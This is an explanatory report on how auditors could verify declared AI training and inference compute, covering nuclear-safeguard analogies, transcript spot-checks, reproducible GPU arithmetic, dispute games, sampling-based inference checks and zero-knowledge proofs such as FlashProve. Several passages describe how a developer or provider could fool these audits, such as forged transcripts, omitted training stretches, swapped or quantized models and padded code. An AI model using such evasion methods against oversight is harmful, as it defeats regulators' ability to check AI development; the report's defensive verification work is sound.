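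For 2014, the IAEA (2015) counted almost a million accounting entries in states' reports, more than 2,700 inspections and design checks, and over 23,000 seals. Some inspections are unannounced. Under additional agreements, inspectors can also enter other locations within 24 hours, sometimes with as little as two hours' notice. They did so 183 times in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. Short notice gives a plant little time to hide anything, so the agency can deter cheating without daily inspections.

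Successful nuclear inspections support a limited conclusion. According to FDD (2017), an American think tank, they are meant to establish that nobody diverted a "significant quantity" of material during the accounting period, usually a year. A significant quantity is roughly the amount needed to make a bomb, or 8 kg for plutonium. Inspectors also check more often for a sudden diversion within the year. Smaller losses can go unnoticed, and even 8 kg is only 0.1% of the total in a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year.

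Balanced accounts at declared plants also can't rule out a secret plant. Before 1991, Iraq secretly pursued nuclear weapons while the IAEA was inspecting its declared material. The agency now also uses satellite images and tests for traces of nuclear material in the environment, but the IAEA (2014) told its member states that accountancy and visits to check it remain the core of the system.

An auditor could count AI chips in much the same way, by adding purchases to the opening stock and subtracting sales and scrapped chips. Checking what the chips did is harder. A kilogram of plutonium that disappears in March is still missing in December, but a chip that spent March on an undeclared training run looks the same in December as one that sat idle. An auditor would therefore need records or measurements from March, and a later surprise visit could not replace them.

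Nuclear safeguards offer a way to protect trade secrets. Fischer and colleagues describe how a country can have the agency treat a commercially sensitive part of a plant as a "black box", which inspectors don't normally enter. Inspectors can still account for the material going in and out. A developer could offer similar terms for a data centre, but an auditor who measured only what went in and out would learn little about which model the chips had been training.

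### From hundreds of factories to a few developers

The villages and factories in these experiments were small. Gujarat's factories each had less than about $2 million in capital, and few Indonesian village heads could have hired engineers to build a road that would fool a core sample. A large AI developer could afford to build convincing false logs, and it might gain far more from them. It is also more exposed to whistleblowers and scandal. These experiments can't show which difference matters more.

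A regulator with only six AI developers to check can audit all of them every year and use random selection only to choose which records, chips and hours to examine. Gujarat's random inspectors wasted many visits on factories with little to hide, but a compute auditor would waste only individual checks, which are much cheaper than visits.

Independent auditors would be harder to find for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, so random assignment could separate a factory from its preferred firm. Far fewer organisations can examine a large training run, so each would repeatedly audit the same developers. An auditor also needs time to learn a developer's systems. For complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time. Olken warns that auditors and the people they audit may find it easier to arrange bribes as they get to know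 each other, which is a reason to rotate auditors often. A regulator could compromise by keeping the main auditor for a few years and regularly changing the team that repeats its checks. Neither experiment ran long enough to test this, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that the people repeating the checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

It would also be hard to tell whether the audits were working. In Gujarat, hundreds of reports just under the limit revealed the fraud. If three developers declared training runs slightly below 10²⁵ FLOP, they might be lying, or they might have planned their runs to stay under the threshold, which is legal. A regulator couldn't learn much from a randomised trial on six companies either. But it could vary the audit rate at random between data centres or months, then have a second team check the same number of records from each and compare how many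 were false.

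## Can auditors confirm a training run by re-running parts of it?

Once a training run has finished, an auditor has only its records, and can test them by re-running parts of the training. Researchers have done this with small models. With the largest models, the hard parts are storing enough intermediate states and getting the same result twice.

### What a training transcript contains

The developer first has to keep a training transcript, a record detailed enough for somebody else to repeat the run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data* (2023), include three things in it:

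- the training data, in the order in which the model saw it
- the code and settings, including the random seed, a number from which the software generates every "random" choice, such as the model's starting parameters
- checkpoints, the snapshots of the model's parameters that the developer saves at regular intervals

A checkpoint should also include the optimiser's state, the running averages that many training programs use to decide how far to move each parameter. An auditor who started from the parameters alone would move them by different amounts and get different results.

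An auditor can calculate the declared compute from the transcript, which gives the model's size and the number of tokens. If the transcript is genuine, the figure for that run is too.

In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the developer uses a Merkle tree to commit to the checkpoints after each pass through the data.

### A spot-check from start to finish

Suppose a run has a million steps and the developer saves a checkpoint every thousand, which divides the run into 1,000 segments. A spot-check of the kind Nguyen and colleagues describe would go like this:

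1. The developer commits to the last checkpoint. A public random number then selects a segment, say number 412.
2. The developer hands over the checkpoints at the start and end of that segment, and the data for the thousand steps between them.
3. The auditor fingerprints these files and compares the fingerprints with the developer's commitments.
4. The auditor loads the starting checkpoint on trusted chips and runs the thousand steps.
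5. The auditor measures how far its own final parameters are from the developer's, and divides that by how far the parameters moved during the segment.

A score of 0 means the developer's and auditor's results are identical. A score of 1 means they differ by as much as training changed the model over the whole segment, as they would if the developer had skipped the training. The auditor accepts any score below a tolerance, which it sets beforehand by re-running honestly trained segments.

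The auditor has to wait until the run ends to draw the segments it will check. If it announced a fixed number of draws during training, the developer would know after the last one that the rest of the run would not be checked. The auditor also needs to confirm that every segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last checkpoint matches the released model. Otherwise, the developer could supply a genuine training transcript from another model. The auditor can confirm both by comparing fingerprints, which takes almost no computation.

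Nguyen and colleagues tested spot-checks on three kinds of small neural network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, by re-running ten segments of each training run. When 10% of a run was fabricated, 31% to 49% of runs passed, depending on the network, compared with the 35% predicted by the sampling formula. When 30% was fabricated, 2% to 4% passed, compared with a predicted 3%, and when half was fabricated, none did. They also tried to detect fabricated runs using only the training statistics the developer had reported, and did barely better than chance.

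### The cost for a run with 1,000 checkpoints

A run at the EU threshold takes about 5.6 million GPU-hours, so each of the 1,000 segments takes 5,600 GPU-hours to repeat, or about $11,200 at $2 an hour. The number of segments the auditor must repeat depends on how many are false:

| False segments | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 162,000 | $325,000 |
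| 10 | 258 | 1.4 million | $2.9 million |
| 1 | 950 | 5.3 million | $10.6 million |

A developer that trained on undeclared data throughout the run would fail almost any check. But if a developer left a stretch of training out of the transcript, the transcript might contain only one false segment, at the point of the omission. Finding that segment through random checks takes nearly as much compute as repeating the run, which is a serious weakness if the checks are meant to catch understated compute.

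Saving more checkpoints makes each check cheaper but takes more storage. With 100,000 segments, 1% of them false, the auditor needs about 300 checks, which cost some $34,000 instead of $2.9 million. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts one copy of the 405 billion parameters of Meta's Llama 3.1 at about 810 gigabytes. A thousand copies take 810 terabytes and 100,000 take 81 petabytes, not counting the optimiser's state. The developer could save fewer copies and recompute the others when an auditor asks for them, but a recomputed checkpoint will match its fingerprint only if the computation gives exactly the same result the second time.

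### From proving ownership to inspecting chips

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced this kind of check, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. They wanted to settle disputes over who owned a model, since a thief would have the finished model but not the checkpoints that led to it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a procedure in which the verifier checks that the starting parameters look random, then re-runs some segments and accepts small differences. Other researchers later forged transcripts that passed some of these checks with less work than honest training.

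Shavit wanted to use transcripts to enforce limits on AI training, including limits agreed between rival states. This is harder than using them to prove who owns a model. A thief gains nothing from a forged transcript that costs more than training a model would, but a developer hiding a violation may be willing to pay twice the cost of the original run. The developer can also base the forgery on the real transcript. Shavit left open how to design a test that would catch such a developer.

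The scheme starts with the chips instead of the declaration. About once every ten days, at a random moment, each AI chip's built-in software would pause the chip and store a fingerprint of the part of the model then in its memory. Inspectors would choose chips at random from a register of every chip made, check them for tampering, and read the fingerprints. The developer would then have to produce a transcript that accounts for each fingerprint. The two sides would test the transcripts by re-running segments on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that is cut off from the outside world so the developer's data and parameters would not leak.

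Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would need to examine each year for a 90% chance of catching a violation within 30 days of its end. For a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations, they would need to examine 771 chips a year for a developer with 100,000 H100s, and about 77,000 for ten million chips. With faster chips, a world stock of ten million would require 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

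These figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the threshold, because a fingerprint from before the threshold isn't evidence of a violation. The chips would also have to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no reliable way to do this, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many chips already sold also lack the necessary security features.

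### Cheap tests on every segment

Choi and colleagues designed tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment, which helps when only one is false. They found that a language model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, then gradually forgets it. Without doing any training, an auditor can therefore take a small sample of the data declared for a segment and measure how well the segment's final checkpoint predicts it, compared with text that the developer kept out of training.

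The main experiment used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and 8.8 billion tokens of text, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Sampling 1% of the data was enough to distinguish honest segments from ones in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared text. When the records of two different runs were joined, the join was detectable because the parameters jumped and the model showed no sign of having memorized the text it had supposedly seen earlier. Published checkpoints of other models with up to a billion parameters showed the same memorization pattern. It was clearer in the larger models and weaker near the end of training.

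These tests add about 1.3% to the compute of the original run. Re-running any suspicious segments costs extra.

The memory test did not detect undeclared data, even when the researchers made a segment 50% longer, because auditors can't test a model on text they don't know about. But the parameters moved noticeably further in that segment than in the others, which gave the auditor a reason to re-run it. Small additions to a few segments could still go undetected. This matters when looking for a hidden backdoor but hardly affects a compute total, since adding 50% more data to one segment in 1,000 raises the total by only 0.05%.

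Choi and colleagues calculate the random seed from a fingerprint of the dataset to stop a developer from tailoring its data to fit a convenient history. Changing a single item changes the starting parameters and reshuffles the data. The developer must therefore know all its data before it starts training, or at least receive it in large batches. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data by attempting tasks. This is a large gap, since developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning in the later stages of training.

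Baker and colleagues build on these tests in their plan for international agreements. They want an auditor to establish that a declaration is faithful, meaning that running the declared work gives the declared result, and unique, meaning that nobody could practically have produced the declaration without doing the work. Re-running random segments tests faithfulness. For uniqueness, they list more than a dozen possible constraints, including random starting parameters, the memory test, and performance that improves with compute at the expected rate. They say it is unclear which constraints would be enough and that experimental testing has been limited.

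A developer willing to use extra compute to forge a training transcript will have none to spare if the auditor can account for all the computing in the data centre. The developer must also commit to the transcript without knowing which tests it will face, and an auditor who keeps the records could apply tests invented years later.

### Why two honest runs differ

Computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

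Different models of GPU divide large sums among their parallel threads differently, so their results can differ slightly. These differences grow during training because each step starts from the result of the last one. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), trained the same image classifier on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, data order and seed. The finished models had different parameters and scored between 89.9% and 90.7% on the same test. Repeated runs on one type of GPU were identical, so an auditor can check a run much more easily by using the developer's type of chip and exact software.

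If the two sides' results differ at all, their fingerprints won't match, so the auditor has to compare whole checkpoints and allow some difference between them. This tolerance may have to be large. For the image classifier in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 on the scale where 1 means no training took place. One segment the auditor drew passed with a score of 0.58 against a tolerance of 0.65, even though the developer had stopped training after 35 of its 50 steps. With the same network, 3% of honest runs failed.

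### Two ways to get identical results

Srivastava and colleagues have the developer compute in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer of the model. Most differences between GPUs are in the extra digits, so rounding removes them. Occasionally, a value is so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU rounds up and another rounds down. The developer records which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

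With this method, training produced exactly the same parameters on all three types of GPU, for both the 23-million-parameter image classifier and a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model. Training took the developer 20% to 40% longer and the auditor 30% to 70% longer. For GPT-2, the record of rounding decisions took up about 20 megabytes per step, less than a hundredth of the space needed to save the parameters at every step. Auditors needed fewer than one in ten million of the recorded decisions, but nobody could tell in advance which ones.

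*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes the order of the arithmetic. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, in which each number in the result is the sum of a long list of products. The software lets the GPU calculate many of these sums at once but makes it add up each list in the same order on every machine, so the method needs no record of rounding. Most of the researchers work at Gensyn, a company that wants to build a network for training AI on strangers' computers.

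The slowdown depends on the model and the chip. Training a Llama model with a billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on a smaller GPU. Fine-tuning a model with eight billion parameters by training only a small add-on took 126% longer.

Neither method is ready for the largest training runs. Arun and colleagues' method supports only 32-bit arithmetic, while developers commonly train in 16-bit or lower precision. Both groups left training across many GPUs to future work, but Meta used 16,384 GPUs to train Llama 3.1 405B. The GPUs in such a cluster constantly add their results together, so an auditor with fewer chips would add them in a different order.

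Getting identical results adds less overhead if the auditor can use the same kind of hardware as the original run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report exact repeatability for a seven-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, with 1.6% to 8.2% overhead. One common way of splitting a larger model between chips is still a problem, because making it repeatable cuts communication speed by 64% to 89%.

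### Could a challenger dispute a training run?

If honest runs always matched exactly, two parties could settle a dispute over a training run as they do on a rollup, by repeatedly halving the disputed computation until a single step remains. Even a run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 84 halvings.

In each round of a dispute, both parties need the state of the computation at the midpoint. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, that state is at least 810 gigabytes, and they must either have saved it or recompute it from the nearest checkpoint. A rollup's dispute program also updates a Merkle tree each time it writes to memory. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, this overhead is probably why rollup software has not carried over to machine learning, and training is harder than inference because it involves far more computation, memory and data.

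Arun and colleagues designed Verde to reduce this overhead. A client gives the same training job to two or more providers, who save a modest number of checkpoints. If their final results differ, the providers send the referee fingerprints of those checkpoints to find the first segment where they disagree. They re-run that segment, saving checkpoints closer together, and repeat this until they reach a single training step. Within that step, they compare fingerprints of each operation, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee repeats only the first operation they disagree on, which takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model.

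Saving more checkpoints at the start reduces re-running later. With 20 checkpoints at each level, each provider re-runs under 6% of the training during a dispute, and the saved parameters of an eight-billion-parameter model take up a few hundred gigabytes. With 100, re-running falls to about 1% and storage rises to a few terabytes.

An honest provider always wins a dispute, but the game needs at least one honest provider and two providers that have each done all the training. For a run at the EU threshold, repeating the training would cost about $11 million, and the second provider would need the developer's private data. This makes a full dispute game impractical for most compute declarations. An auditor making spot-checks would still benefit if re-running the training gave identical results, because it could insist on an exact match and let the developer store fewer checkpoints.

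### Proofs that avoid re-running

With a zero-knowledge proof, an auditor would not have to repeat the training or see the data. But Arun and colleagues estimate that making the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation being proved. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, for a network with ten million parameters. Their own method took six seconds for a similar task.

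Some researchers have therefore narrowed what they prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs for fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a model. A proof fails if the developer skips or reorders updates, or uses data that an agreed policy doesn't allow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves facts about the finished model, such as how well it predicts a given text. Proving the operations it covered took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. But the proof deliberately leaves out the training steps, so it can't confirm how much compute the developer used.

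In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design for full-scale training that combines a proof with spot-checks. During training, the developer commits to intermediate results at every step, and devices on the network fingerprint the messages between machines so the developer can't report a computation that never happened. The auditor then picks a step, one of its results (a large table of numbers) and 4,605 random entries in that table. The developer repeats the step on its own chips and proves only that those entries are correct. If at least 1% of the table is wrong, the chance that the audit misses every error is about one in 10²⁰.

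Each proof also includes a running total of operations, which can't exceed a limit the developer declared at the start. This would be very useful for compute thresholds. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, the scheme would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly to make training repeatable.

Nobody has built the system yet. Its designers think a working version is about three years away and list 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters, which they say nobody has demonstrated. But they credit VeriLoRA, an earlier system, with proving single fine-tuning steps on a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds each. These statements are consistent only if the first refers to full training in the GPU's own arithmetic, since VeriLoRA uses an approximation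 and trains only an add-on. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

The experiments so far cover different parts of the problem:

| Source | What the researchers tested | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Spot-checks of complete runs | 100,000 to 500,000 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Identical results on different GPUs | 23 million and 117 million |
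| Choi and colleagues | Cheap tests on every segment | 124 million, with some tests at up to 1 billion |
| Arun and colleagues | Fixed-order arithmetic on one GPU | 1 billion for training, 8 billion for fine-tuning |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Repeatable training on eight identical GPUs | 7 billion |

Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the formula 6 × P × D. The EU threshold is about 1.5 million times higher.

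### What a passed check proves

If a segment passes, the auditor knows that the declared data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next, within the tolerance. The auditor also has good evidence for the run's total compute if enough random segments pass, each segment starts from the checkpoint where the previous one ended, and the tests that need little compute show nothing odd.

That total may still differ from the one the European Commission asks for, which generally includes compute spent generating synthetic data that the developer threw away. A transcript of the training run shows only the data the developer kept, so the auditor would need separate records of the data generation.

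A passed check doesn't show that the work was useful. A developer that wanted to inflate its compute total could declare code full of pointless calculations, and an auditor who re-ran the code would get the declared result. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting the code for such padding, but consider this harder than spotting a workload declared twice.

A genuine transcript also does not rule out other training. Shavit encourages companies to publish fingerprints of their transcripts but acknowledges that this would not prove they had disclosed every model they trained. Even the running total in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design includes only the operations in the run that the developer committed to.

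## Can auditors confirm inference by sampling requests?

An inference declaration states which model a provider ran, how many requests or tokens it processed, and how much compute that took. The figures should agree with each other. At two operations per parameter for each token, a billion tokens from a model that uses 17 billion parameters take about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, an auditor has to count only the parameters used. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token, so counting all of them would overstate its compute by a factor of about 24.

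Re-running requests can expose two kinds of false declaration. A provider might run a smaller model than it declares to save money, or it might declare requests it never processed to disguise time its chips spent training a new model.

Inference suits random checks much better than training does. If a training run at the EU threshold has 1,000 checkpoints, repeating one segment takes 5,600 GPU-hours. A 1,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8.1 × 10¹⁴ operations, or less than two seconds on an H100 at half its peak speed. Three hundred such checks take about eight minutes of chip time, although the auditor needs several chips to hold the model and time to load it.

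The records are also small. Every request starts from the same parameters, so the provider can keep one copy of the model and a few kilobytes of text per request. Swapping in a cheaper model saves little money unless the provider does it often, so if this fraud is occurring, an auditor can expect a large share of the records to be false.

### A dispute game for a model's answers

Ethereum can't run a language model to settle a dispute over the model's output. Even multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 integer matrices would exceed the limit on computation in one block. Conway and colleagues designed opML so that Ethereum has to run only one instruction.

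They compile the same program twice. The submitter produces the answer with one version, which runs quickly on ordinary processors or GPUs. The other version runs on a simple virtual machine whose instructions Ethereum can re-run. If a challenger gets a different answer, the two sides settle the dispute with the same halving game that rollups use.

opML's virtual machine can address only about 4 gigabytes of memory, but the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model used in testing takes up 26. opML therefore carries out much of the dispute at close to normal speed and loads data into the virtual machine only when needed. An ordinary PC with 32 gigabytes of memory and no GPU can run the model.

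Halving also requires honest runs to match exactly. opML avoids rounding differences by using fixed-point numbers, which keep a set number of digits after the point, and software that does floating-point arithmetic identically on every machine. Fixed-point numbers make the model slightly less accurate. A commercial provider would have to rebuild its service around this arithmetic, because an honest provider that kept its usual software could lose a dispute over a rounding difference.

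*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) objects that opML makes users wait through a challenge window, typically seven days, before an answer is final. This delay is a serious drawback for an AI agent that has to act on the answer, but it hardly matters for a declaration that a provider files once a year.

### Disputes that allow for rounding

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) lets providers keep their normal GPU software and allows small differences between runs. The model's owner first commits to the model's parameters, its sequence of operations, and a tolerance for each operation. Each operation is a calculation on whole tables of numbers, such as a matrix multiplication.

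A challenger re-runs the model and opens a dispute if the result differs from the provider's by more than the tolerance. The provider then divides the computation into several parts and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The challenger picks the first part whose output is outside the tolerance, and the two sides repeat the process on that part until they reach a single operation whose inputs they agree on.

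A referee can judge that operation in two ways. The first uses a mathematical limit on rounding error. When a computer adds k numbers, the error is at most about k × u times the sum of their sizes, where u is the largest relative error from rounding once. Errors in different directions tend to cancel, so the error stays within 4 × √k × u times that sum with a probability of at least 99.93%. For 4,096 numbers, this limit is 16 times tighter.

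The other way is to measure how much honest results differ. Yao and colleagues ran each model on several types of GPU, recorded the differences for every operation, and set the tolerance at three times those differences for safety. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the mathematical worst case. If the worst-case limit can't settle a dispute, a small committee re-runs the operation and votes on whether the provider's result is within the measured tolerance. The system therefore relies on an honest majority of the committee as well as on arithmetic.

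To test the tolerances, the researchers played a dishonest provider who tries to change a model's answer by slightly altering intermediate results. The provider knows every tolerance and stays within it. Against the easiest targets, where the false answer was already fairly close to winning, these attacks succeeded at the following rates:

| Tolerance | BERT-large | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical worst case | 58.6% | 12.6% |
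| Limit that holds with 99.93% probability | 0% | 2.4% |
| Measured differences, tripled | 0% | 0% |

The measured tolerances also produced no disputes over 1,000 honest inputs for each model. By the sampling formula, that result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.3%, or 30 false alarms in 10,000 checks.

The extra bookkeeping made Qwen3-8B only 0.3% slower. However, the tests used 32-bit arithmetic, and large providers commonly use lower precision. TAO is also meant for models whose parameters are public, though Yao and colleagues note that a provider could show the commitments for a private model to approved parties. A challenger needs about as much computing power as the provider used for the request, so an auditor could easily check a few hundred requests.

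### Repeating an answer with the same random numbers

An auditor with the right to see a provider's records can check inference without a dispute game. It can re-run a sample of requests itself and score how well each answer fits the declared model, as *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) proposes.

To choose the next token, a language model gives every possible token a score. The software adds some random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

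z = ℓ + T × g

Here ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is the noise, and T is the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the answers are. The noise comes from a random seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can reproduce the noise and calculate every total.

Suppose the auditor's totals are 12.4 for "road", 12.3 for "street" and 7.0 for "river". If the provider's answer has "road", the gap is zero. If it has "street", the gap is 0.1, which a rounding difference could explain. If it has "river", the gap is 5.4, which probably has some cause other than rounding. The auditor caps the largest gaps so that a few outliers don't decide the result, then averages the gaps over many tokens.

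The method requires no extra computation from the provider. Re-running a request is also often three to five times faster than the original work, because the auditor already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens together instead of generating them one by one.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, collecting about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups per model. When the provider was honest, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. They also tested whether the method could detect quantization, which saves memory by storing numbers with fewer bits. When the provider cut the model's parameters from 16 bits to four, 300 tokens were enough to detect the change almost perfectly. Using 8-bit numbers only for the intermediate results the model keeps about earlier tokens was a subtler change, and took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

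The seed makes the test much harder to cheat. Without it, an auditor can only check whether the declared model was likely to produce the answer. Karvonen and colleagues defeated this test by adjusting a quantized model's temperature until its answers looked as likely, on average, as the declared model's. A regulator should also stop providers from choosing a convenient seed afterwards, perhaps by requiring them to calculate it from the request's number.

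A second version of DiFR compares compressed intermediate results from inside the model and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization. The provider must record the extra data while answering each request. *TOPLOC* (Ong and colleagues, 2025) works similarly and reports no false positives or negatives in its own tests. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models missed small changes such as quantization, though the data it collects can reveal them.

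Both of these methods confirm that a text and a set of intermediate results belong together, but not that the model generated the text. A provider could copy text from the web, run it through the declared model once, and record genuine intermediate results. Since reading text is often three to five times faster than generating it, the provider could declare three to five hours of inference for every hour it did and use the remaining time for training. The test with seeds would expose this, because the model would not have produced those words.

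For models with public parameters, an outsider can already do a basic version of this check by sending a provider requests at a temperature of zero, which removes the noise, and comparing the answers with those from their own copy of the model. This can catch a provider that routinely serves a cheaper model, but it doesn't show how many requests the provider processed for other customers.

### How much difference to tolerate

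Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran the same input through the same software 1,000 times, with no random noise, and got 80 different answers. One reason is that the order of additions depends on how many other requests the server is handling. In a mixture-of-experts model, other customers' requests can also affect which parts of the model process a token. An auditor who required an exact match would therefore accuse many honest providers.

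The auditor can measure normal variation on trusted chips and set the threshold so that, for example, only 1% of honest samples fail. But an audit of 300 honest samples would average three false alarms and have a 95% chance of at least one. A provider that had falsified 1% of its records would have about six failures, but an honest provider would have six or more about 8% of the time. The same audit would be decisive against a provider that had quantized its model for every customer, since nearly all 300 samples would fail.

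To find rarer fraud, the auditor could use the first test as a screen, then re-run the failed samples on the provider's type of GPU or require the provider to repeat them in a way that gives identical results every time. Karvonen and colleagues note that identical results are possible if the model, software and hardware all stay fixed.

A looser tolerance reduces false alarms but lets a dishonest provider deviate further without being caught. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted normal variation from two types of GPU, the A100 and H200, their standard test could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on their largest model. An auditor could reliably detect the change by using the same hardware and software as the provider, or by giving more weight to rare large gaps.

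They also had to decide what counted as honest inference. For this model, one widely used software package's results differed from the others' by about as much as if the stored intermediate values had been quantized to 8 bits. They left the package out of their main analysis because accepting it would have meant accepting that quantization too. A regulator would have to make similar choices, and a provider would have a reason to argue for accepting the widest possible range of hardware and software.

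How strict the tolerance should be depends on what the declaration is for. Quantization hardly changes the number of operations but can greatly reduce GPU-hours, so an auditor could ignore it when checking a total in FLOP but not when checking GPU-hours. Swapping in a model a tenth of the size changes both. According to Yao and colleagues, model swaps and undeclared quantization typically fall far outside even the loose mathematical limits on rounding. A compute auditor can therefore use a looser tolerance than someone who needs to know that nobody has tampered with a particular answer.

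Even when a provider clearly fails a check, the cause may be an honest mistake. A bug in Anthropic's service went unnoticed for weeks and stopped the model from choosing its most likely tokens, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. A provider with such a bug would fail many checks without deliberately misreporting anything.

### Proofs that need no re-running

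The methods so far require an auditor or challenger to have a copy of the model and to read customers' requests. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can keep the model secret. It publishes a commitment to the model's parameters, then proves that the model with those parameters produced a given answer.

Until recently, such proofs were extremely slow. Conway and colleagues mention a one-million-parameter model that took about 80 minutes to prove. A later system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through LLaMA-2-13B, which has 13 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues report that a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days if every token needed its own proof. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

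Random checks make slow proofs more practical. Chan and colleagues combine them with secure hardware, a sealed-off part of a chip that runs the model and signs a statement of which program it ran. The signature lets the customer use the answer immediately. In case somebody has broken the hardware's protection, the system also picks about 1% of batches at random and requires a zero-knowledge proof for one request in each. If a proof takes 1,000 times as much computing as the request itself, proving 1% of all requests instead would add ten times the computing used by the whole service. Chan and colleagues, who work for the company DGrid AI, tested their design only in simulations.

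*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced FlashProve on 2 November, a much faster system that Anthropic researchers built with colleagues at institutions including MIT and EPFL. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick. It proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, or about 94 times when the ordinary service runs at the heaviest load tested.

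Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, attributes the speed to three design choices:

- The work grows with the 17 billion parameters that the model uses for each token, not with all 400 billion.
- The system makes its proofs after the answers are finished, so it can process many tokens together.
- It loads the model into the GPU a piece at a time, so a single GPU is enough.

Committing to the model takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes. An auditor can check it in 21 seconds on one thread of an ordinary processor, without a GPU or a copy of the model.

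FlashProve is still a prototype and can handle at most 1,024 tokens per request. Many real requests are far longer, especially when an AI agent works through a large document or a software project. A provider could avoid checks by declaring that most of its compute went to long requests, unless the auditor used another method for those.

There may also be gaps between the theory and the software. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that one version of the verifier accepts only valid statements. It then wrote a faster verifier for everyday use, and the two gave the same results on every test. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe exactly the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

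### A budget for 200,000 GPUs

In Cankaya's design for mutual checks between rival states, set out in the system overview, 200,000 GPUs do the declared work and another 100 only prove randomly chosen pieces of it. Each of those 100 GPUs makes about 108 proofs a day, for a total of 10,800. If all of them pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.028% of that day's records were false (3 divided by 10,800).

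If every record represents the same amount of compute, 0.028% of the fleet is 56 GPUs. Running all year, they would provide about 490,000 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what a training run at the EU threshold needs. The proving GPUs add only 0.05% to the fleet.

The result assumes that the provider commits to a complete list of records before the random draw and that a false record always fails the check. The budget also assumes a small model. A rate of 108 proofs a day is one every 800 seconds, which matches zkLLM's speed for a model with 13 billion parameters. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a GPU could make only three or four proofs a day for a model with 405 billion parameters. Chan and colleagues expect proving time to grow faster than model size.

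FlashProve changes the budget a great deal. It proves 24 requests of 1,024 tokens in under four minutes, which comes to about 9,300 a day on one H100:

| Proof system and model | Proofs per GPU per day | Largest false share that 100 GPUs could miss | Equivalent in a fleet of 200,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 13 billion parameters | 108 | 0.028% | 56 GPUs |
| zkLLM, 405 billion parameters, if time grows in proportion | 3.5 | 0.86% | 1,700 GPUs |
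| FlashProve, 400 billion parameters, 17 billion used per token | 9,300 | 0.0003% | Less than 1 GPU |

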